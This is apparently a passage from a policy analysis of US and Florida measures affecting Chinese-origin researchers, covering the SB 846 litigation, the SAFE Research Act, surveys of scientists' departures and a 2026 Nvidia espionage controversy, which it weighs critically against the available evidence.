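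To approve a hire, the board must find it valuable to students and the university and "not detrimental to the safety or security of the United States or its residents". The university must submit the other party's name and location, the dates, purpose, benefits, risks and budget, the number of participants, and anything else the chancellor of the state university system requests. These requirements suit an exchange programme better than the hiring of a teaching assistant. A university that skips the process can lose state performance funding, so not hiring is often the safest choice for an administrator.

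Florida International University offered doctoral places to Zhipeng Yin, in computer science, and Zhen Guo, in materials engineering, both Chinese citizens on F-1 student visas. Each offer included a teaching assistantship worth $27,510 a year and a tuition waiver. Guo flew in from China on 16 December 2023. Four days later the university told him that the assistantship would have to wait several months for approval. Yin had already moved from New York and signed a 13-month lease when he received the same news in January. Both began paying their own tuition. When they sued in March 2024, the university had not yet asked the board to approve either of them.

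Zhengfei Guan, a Chinese-born permanent resident and professor at the University of Florida, joined the suit because the law had delayed his hiring. The ACLU of Florida, the Chinese American Legal Defense Alliance and the law firm Perkins Coie represented the three, in coordination with the Scholar Forum.

They challenged SB 846 on three constitutional grounds, arguing that federal law on immigration and foreign affairs overrides, or "preempts", it; that it denies equal protection by using domicile as a proxy for national origin and race; and that "domicile" is too vague to satisfy due process. Florida replied that the students should blame their university, which had never applied for an exemption. The state also argued that the law protected its own security, and that a state needs only a rational basis for treating temporary visa holders differently.

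In February 2025, Magistrate Judge Eduardo Sanchez found that the preemption claim was likely to succeed. He noted that the board had to decide whether a student endangered the United States, which the federal government had already decided when it issued the visa. Federal rules also treat a campus assistantship as part of a student's academic programme, so Florida was in effect changing the terms of a federal visa. He also found that Guan had not shown the concrete injury required to sue.

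The discrimination claim failed at this stage. Sanchez reasoned that people can change their domicile but not their ancestry, and that SB 846 does not apply to a Chinese person domiciled in France, for example. He read the statements from DeSantis's office as aimed at the Communist Party rather than at Chinese people generally. He also found no support for the claim that the law overwhelmingly affected Chinese people. The complaint cited a press report that 40 per cent of the University of Florida's international graduate students in 2020 came from China, which is well short of an overwhelming share.

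Sanchez's point about domicile is less convincing for students than for most people. To qualify for an F-1 visa, a student must have a foreign residence that he has "no intention of abandoning". Florida courts define domicile as the permanent home to which a person intends to return. A student from Beijing who honestly meets the visa condition will therefore usually be domiciled in China, and he can't change that without undermining his right to be in the United States. For these students, classifying people by domicile is nearly the same as classifying them by nationality. That would not necessarily have changed the result, because Sanchez also held that laws about temporary visa holders need only a rational basis, and the plaintiffs did not dispute that SB 846 had one.

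The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Report and Recommendation* (2025), issued by District Judge Jose Martinez on 28 March, adopted the recommendation and barred Florida from using the law to block student jobs that F-1 visas already authorised. In the ACLU of Florida's *Federal Court Blocks Discriminatory Florida Law*, legal director Daniel Tilley said that international students across the state could now study and work without fear. Florida appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit narrowed the injunction to the plaintiffs, so the state could enforce the law against everyone else. The court was due to hear argument in April 2026. The narrowing is the latest ruling listed on the ACLU of Florida's case page, *Yin v. Diaz*.

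The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) celebrated Sanchez's recommendation as a step towards ensuring that "nationality or origin" never limits talent. But Yin and Guo won on the much narrower ground that judging foreign students' security risk is a federal job, and that reasoning does not help a student whose visa Rubio wants to revoke.

Florida has since gone further. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that new state laws prohibit contracts with countries of concern and end existing agreements and grants. One bill from that session, the Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/CS/HB 905* (2026), would require universities to terminate certain agreements under SB 846's section by a fixed date. Florida has also paused university hiring through the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Turner (2026) reports in *Florida universities asked to extend H-1B visa hiring pause* that state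 officials were asking university leaders in November 2026 to extend the pause by at least a month. The pause applies to international staff in general, so it does not profile Chinese researchers, but it still excludes many of them.

Citizens and permanent residents are exempt from SB 846, but the groups argue that such laws still affect how people treat them. Some evidence for this comes from SB 264, a companion law that restricts property purchases by many Chinese citizens, and from similar laws elsewhere. In the 2024 survey by the Committee of 100 and NORC that Zhao cites, 67 per cent of Chinese American respondents thought that state limits on land ownership by Chinese citizens made others treat them worse. The survey did not measure how others actually behaved. The courts have not settled whether SB 264's purchase restriction is constitutional. According to the ACLU's *Shen v. Simpson*,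 the Eleventh Circuit ruled in November 2025 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge it, and that the restriction did not apply to three of them who wanted to buy.

### The SAFE Research Act

In Congress, the Scholar Forum fought a proposal that would have applied to US citizens as well. The SAFE Research Act, which House members attached to the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2026, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked with institutions linked to China or another foreign adversary in the previous five years. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that taxpayers should not pay for research that helps a rival's military.

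In October, the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) asked the Armed Services Committees to strike the provision. It objected that the five-year look-back would punish researchers for work that was "lawful, allowed, or even encouraged" at the time. It also feared that the wording might ban co-authorship and was broad enough to cover every kind of collaboration. It warned that vague rules leave room for biased enforcement, mostly against scientists of Chinese descent.

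The complaint about retroactive punishment is strong even if no one was biased. The word "encouraged" is more doubtful, because five years before late 2025 was 2020, two years after the National Institutes of Health began warning universities about foreign infiltration. The proposed rule would have treated all co-authors of Chinese scientists the same way, whatever their own ancestry. It would probably still have affected Chinese-origin researchers most, since they are more likely to have colleagues in China, but that unequal effect would not prove an intent to discriminate.

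Congress left the provision out of the final defence act that December. The Asian American Scholar Forum does not oppose research security as such. Its *Representative Khanna and CAPAC Chair Meng Deliver Letter* (2026) backs a letter from two Democratic members of Congress that urged the National Science Foundation to keep protecting American research and praised the foundation's SECURE programme. Kusakawa asked for rules based on data, but did not say what data would justify a restriction.

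### Fear and departures

On practical grounds, the groups argue that all these measures drive talent away. The Florida court papers contain a small example. In autumn 2023 Guan wanted to hire Da Gao, a researcher from China, for a postdoctoral position. The university's checks under SB 846 delayed Gao's start date from October to November, and then indefinitely. In January he took a job at Shanghai International Studies University and cited the Florida university's "unreasonable policy" as one reason he had looked elsewhere. Guan studies the economics of citrus disease, a field with few if any secrets to protect from China. But Sanchez treated the move as Gao's own decision and noted that about 18 people had applied for the position. Even with the emails in evidence, it is difficult to say how much the policy contributed to Gao's choice.

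Surveys give larger numbers, but they measure feelings and intentions. In 2021, while the China Initiative was still running, the Committee of 100 and the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists at leading American research universities. Among those of Chinese descent, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with 9 per cent of the others. About half feared government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of the others. This is the more useful of the two main surveys because its comparison group shows that scientists of Chinese descent were more anxious than their colleagues. It did not measure how many of the frightened scientists were in danger, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

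The other survey, by academics at Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached more than 1,300 scientists of Chinese heritage. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and that almost two thirds worried about collaborating with China. Some had stopped applying for federal grants. Recruiting top international students was harder than five years earlier, according to 86 per cent, but the pandemic had closed borders and consulates during that period. Because the sample included no scientists of other backgrounds, the survey cannot show how much of the difficulty was due to the pandemic.

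The same team counted at least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists who switched their affiliation from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, according to Lo's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*. The Scholar Forum, which published the findings, attributed the number to a chilling effect from US policy.

The count of departures is better evidence than a survey because it records what people did, but it doesn't show why they did it. A postdoctoral researcher who had always planned to go home counts the same as a tenured professor who fled an investigation. The total also leaves out how many scientists moved the other way. In 2021 the pandemic was still separating families, and Chinese universities were growing and recruiting abroad, with state schemes offering generous pay. Yu Xie, the Princeton sociologist who presented the report, said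 that scientists had been leaving for China for some time, but "particularly" since the China Initiative. The groups' case depends on the Initiative having caused that increase. Testing this would mean comparing these scientists with Chinese scientists in Britain or Canada, who faced the same pandemic and the same job offers but not the same prosecutions.

Both surveys and the departure count also predate SB 846 and Rubio's announcement, so they can't measure the effect of either, but they make it plausible that such measures would frighten people. The effect may take time to appear. Junming Huang, who co-wrote the Harvard, Princeton and MIT study, told Physics World that Chinese scientists' attitudes did not begin to change until a year after the China Initiative started, and that he expected the recovery to take longer.

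More recent evidence from artificial intelligence, the field where an exodus would worry Washington most, suggests, however, that leading researchers have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed up 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Those 87 had established careers and, in many cases, good salaries, and they had stayed through the China Initiative and the pandemic. A student choosing between doctoral offers in Miami and Singapore has much less to give up. Visa revocations and hiring bans mainly affect people at that stage, and Carnegie's count doesn't include anyone who never came to the United States.

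## Suspicion of Chinese-origin people in AI and chips

On 25 June 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on economic espionage and on Chinese influence in state and local government. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported testimony that China had spent decades stealing American ideas and technologies, that it had recently begun stealing advances in AI, and that its military would be the first to benefit. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a campaign that combines cyber espionage, human intelligence, academic collaboration and commercial investment.

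Hacking a company is a crime whoever does it, but academic collaboration and investment are usually legal, so investigators have to choose which collaborators and investors to look at. Shedd's description gives them a reason to look at both groups but no criteria for choosing people within them, and the advocacy groups fear that investigators will choose by ancestry.

### What Yang asked for

John Yang of Advancing Justice accepted at the same hearing that the threat was real, but told the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". In his written testimony, he proposed requiring agents to have "specific, articulable evidence of conduct" before investigating someone with ties to China. Ancestry, national origin or a mere "nexus to China" would not be enough. The FBI's guidelines already require an articulable factual basis for a full investigation, but not for an "assessment", the lowest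 stage, so the proposal would matter most at the beginning of a case. It might have spared Anming Hu much of his 21 months of surveillance. It would also make some real thefts harder to detect, because an undisclosed Chinese job is sometimes the first visible sign of one.

Yang also wants Congress to make agencies report how many investigations they open, how many they close without charges and how many end in convictions. This would fill the largest gap in the evidence on the China Initiative, which is the lack of data on investigations that never led to an indictment. Counterintelligence agents probably close most cases without charges whatever the country, so a high closure rate for China would mean little without the rates for Russia or Iran. Yang also asks agencies to report the demographic patterns of their investigations, which would help show whether people were suspected because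 of their links to China or because of their ancestry.

His third main proposal is for clear, standard disclosure rules that apply only to future conduct, and a chance for researchers to correct honest mistakes without being fired or referred for prosecution. The Justice Department has counted voluntary corrections in a researcher's favour since 2022, but that doesn't stop a university from dismissing the researcher. Yang's proposal would not protect researchers who lied, so someone would still have to decide whether a mistake was honest.

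The Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF, 2026) briefed congressional staff before the hearing. Its director, Gisela Perez Kusakawa, repeated the groups' warning about lost talent and added that immigrants founded or co-founded 59 per cent of America's privately held billion-dollar companies. The figure is a good argument for immigration in general, but it covers immigrants from every country and does not measure how many people investigations drive away. The Forum also told its members that one witness had called for stripping 1.5 million Chinese Americans of their citizenship. If its account is accurate, that proposal went far beyond research security and would have affected people whose citizenship is supposed to protect them from such rules.

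Yang's three proposals would bind federal agencies and the researchers they fund. Most people who build AI models and chips work for private companies, where a manager can act on a suspicion without opening an investigation or leaving a public record. Five months after the hearing, a scandal at the most important of those companies showed how such suspicion can start.

### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia is a key supplier of the processors used to train and run advanced AI. In late October 2026, newspapers began reporting on a personal relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a Taiwan-born American, and Alice Huang, a Chinese national and former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer. (The two are not related.) The New York Times then reported on a classified memo by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. The memo indicated that China's Ministry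 of State Security, its main spy agency, had recruited her, potentially as an asset.

Other officials interpreted the same intelligence differently. According to a Reuters report of 26 November, published as AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), officials agreed that she had been in contact with people associated with the ministry but disagreed about what the contact meant. The FBI assessed that the intelligence did not show her to be an officer or an asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA found no clear sign that she had held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but did not rule out new evidence emerging. Some officials thought the contact itself indicated cooperation. These accounts come from unnamed people describing classified reports, so outsiders cannot check them.

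Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) reported that Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had also reached no conclusion on whether Alice Huang was a spy. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in her innocence, but its account of the FBI and CIA positions matches Reuters'. Days later, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) reported a new inquiry, separate from an existing one into possible breaches of export controls. A person can break the law on foreign agents without stealing anything, so even a conviction would not establish that Nvidia had lost secrets.

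Congress moved faster than the investigators. On 5 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Jensen Huang for a closed-door briefing. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), they described Alice Huang as "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset". The full headline omitted "publicly reported" and called her a "Chinese Intelligence Asset". A week later Jensen Huang lost his job, and the chairmen sent a second request, which also went to Nvidia's general counsel and an under secretary of commerce. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. In his interview on 1 December he said that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and that the government had never warned him about her.

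### From one person to every Chinese national

On December 5, the New York Times reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, had "broadly confirmed" Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence. Political Wire relayed the story under the headline *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026), which again left out the qualifier.

Clarke (2026), in *No, New York Times*, quotes Ratcliffe as saying that "any Chinese national" is subject to laws under which "they are required to share information with Chinese intelligence services". Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, thinks Ratcliffe meant the National Intelligence Law of 2017, and says the law is widely misunderstood. He objects that if the remark confirmed anything about Alice Huang, it confirmed that all Chinese nationals have ties to Chinese intelligence.

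Others found the point persuasive. *Enough With the Implausible 'Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy' Spin* (Geraghty, 2026), a comment for the conservative magazine National Review, highlighted it. John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, made a similar claim after the interview on 1 December, faulting Jensen Huang for not knowing about laws that "force every Chinese national to comply with the demands of the CCP" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

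As with visas, Beijing's power to pressure its citizens gives an employer a reason to limit who sees its most valuable secrets. But a legal duty to cooperate that applies to every Chinese national does not help identify which of them are spies. It may even weaken the case against Alice Huang. According to AsiaOne, the CIA's own analysis was that she was in touch with the ministry because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate. If so, the contact shows that the ministry was interested in her, but is weaker evidence that she had chosen to work for it.

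Ratcliffe's argument also applies only to Chinese citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, and under its law a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and naturalises there automatically loses Chinese nationality. The argument therefore does not apply to a naturalised American engineer from Shanghai, let alone an engineer born in California to Taiwanese parents.

### From Chinese nationals to Asian Americans

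Public coverage did not maintain this distinction. On 9 November, the New York Post's front page read "HUANG HUANG BANG BANG", and The Economist used the tagline "Two Huangs don't make a right". Two days later, the Asian American Journalists Association (AAJA, 2026) objected to headlines that turned Asian surnames into punchlines. It called reporting on alleged espionage "legitimate and important" but asked editors not to cast "entire communities under suspicion". The puns make a joke of a surname that Jensen Huang and Alice Huang share with many uninvolved people, though they are not accusations or evidence about hiring.

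*Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reports that the effects fell particularly on women. April Moh, a board member of the civil rights group Stand with Asian Americans, relayed accounts from women in technology. Some got odd looks from colleagues and questions about the security of their laptops when they visited China, and someone jokingly asked another woman whether she was a spy. Social media users shared a collage of chief executives with Asian partners, and the writer May-lee Chai complained that it implied the women were somehow like the suspected spy. President Trump, who had pushed for Jensen Huang's reinstatement, told reporters that people usually call any beautiful woman from China a spy.

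It is unclear from Moh's account whether the laptop questions were profiling. Many technology companies restrict the devices that employees take to China, and a security officer who asks everyone travelling there about their laptops is following a sensible rule. It would be profiling if colleagues asked only the women with Chinese names.

KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* (2026) described a similar worry that suspicion would fall on people with no connection to the case. Wang (2026), who runs the Asian American Business Development Center, argued in *One Man's Fall Should Not Stain 24 Million* that when a white chief executive resigns over a personal scandal, few people ask whether white Americans are fit to lead companies. He is right about that, but his comparison leaves out the alleged link to a foreign spy agency. A white executive in the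 same position would also have faced questions from Congress, but people probably would not have doubted the loyalty of other white engineers.

### Proven theft and smuggled chips

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study China's acquisition of foreign technology, argued that spying, export-control evasion and personal misconduct can overlap, but each requires different evidence and a different remedy. Their paper, CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), was published the day before Jensen Huang lost his job. They thought it reasonable to investigate, since advanced chips are an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. But "reasonable scrutiny", they wrote, "is not a finding of compromise", and evidence of an attempted operation does not show that technology was stolen.

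From what is publicly known, the case of Alice Huang is an allegation supported by some intelligence. It may have been an attempted operation, but nobody has publicly shown a loss. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security information were compromised, though a board is not a neutral judge of its own company.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked as a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state, which they never had to prove in the research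 integrity cases.

The Ding case has lessons for both sides. He was convicted on evidence of his conduct, as Yang would want, including the copying, the uploads and the concealed business. Yet according to the indictment, Google searched his network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google was right to follow up this link to China, which was a specific act by one employee, whereas a Chinese birthplace or surname would have pointed equally to thousands of his colleagues. One conviction does not show how common such theft is, and here, as with the prosecution statistics, Beijing may recruit mainly among people of Chinese origin.

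Legislators' best argument for closer scrutiny concerns chips. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026), the three chairmen said they still wanted answers about "mass smuggling" of Nvidia products and their diversion to the Chinese military. One of Reuters' sources said the CIA's reporting dealt mainly with Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed and the company's diversion of chips to China, which many officials consider a greater threat than the relationship. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, and Jensen Huang told the committees that, to the best of his knowledge, it had diverted nothing.

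Investigators can answer this question about shipments and customers from invoices and data-centre inspections, without considering anyone's ancestry. Moolenaar's main remedy, export-control legislation in the annual defence bill, also targets what companies sell and to whom. In this respect, his policy is much closer to Yang's standard than his remark about "every Chinese national" suggests.

Export law makes nationality relevant inside companies. If an employer in the United States shows controlled chip technology to a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the government treats this as an export to China, and the employer may need a licence. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. A chip company can lawfully ask some applicants about their immigration status, but the rule gives it no reason to reject a Chinese American citizen. A cautious manager who is unsure of the rule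 may still avoid hiring anyone of Chinese origin.

### How often employers act on suspicion

The reaction to the Nvidia affair includes no measure of how often that happens. Moh's stories are second-hand and come from an organisation that represents people who complain of discrimination. The polls record public opinion. In the Asian American Foundation's annual survey, which ABC News also cites, at least half of US adults described Asian Americans at work as "respectful" or "reliable", and only one in ten as "assertive". That may help explain why Asian Americans are passed over for leadership, but seeing them as reliable does not obviously imply suspecting them of spying. The Foundation's 2025 finding on doubts about Asian Americans' loyalty is more relevant, but it predates the affair and does not single out employers.

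A résumé experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers would send AI and chip companies matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name and stated citizenship. Varying the two separately would let them distinguish caution about export licences from prejudice against Chinese names. Discrimination complaints would help less, because rejected applicants rarely learn why, and the federal agency that receives the complaints keeps individual ones confidential. Hiring figures for the months after November 2026 would be hard to interpret because AI companies' share prices were falling at the same time.

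Yang told the committee that family or financial ties to China lead to disproportionate denials of security clearances, compared with similar ties to other countries. If true, this would be direct evidence of unequal treatment. Clearances determine who can work on military AI. Yang gave no figures, but the government holds the records needed to check his claim.
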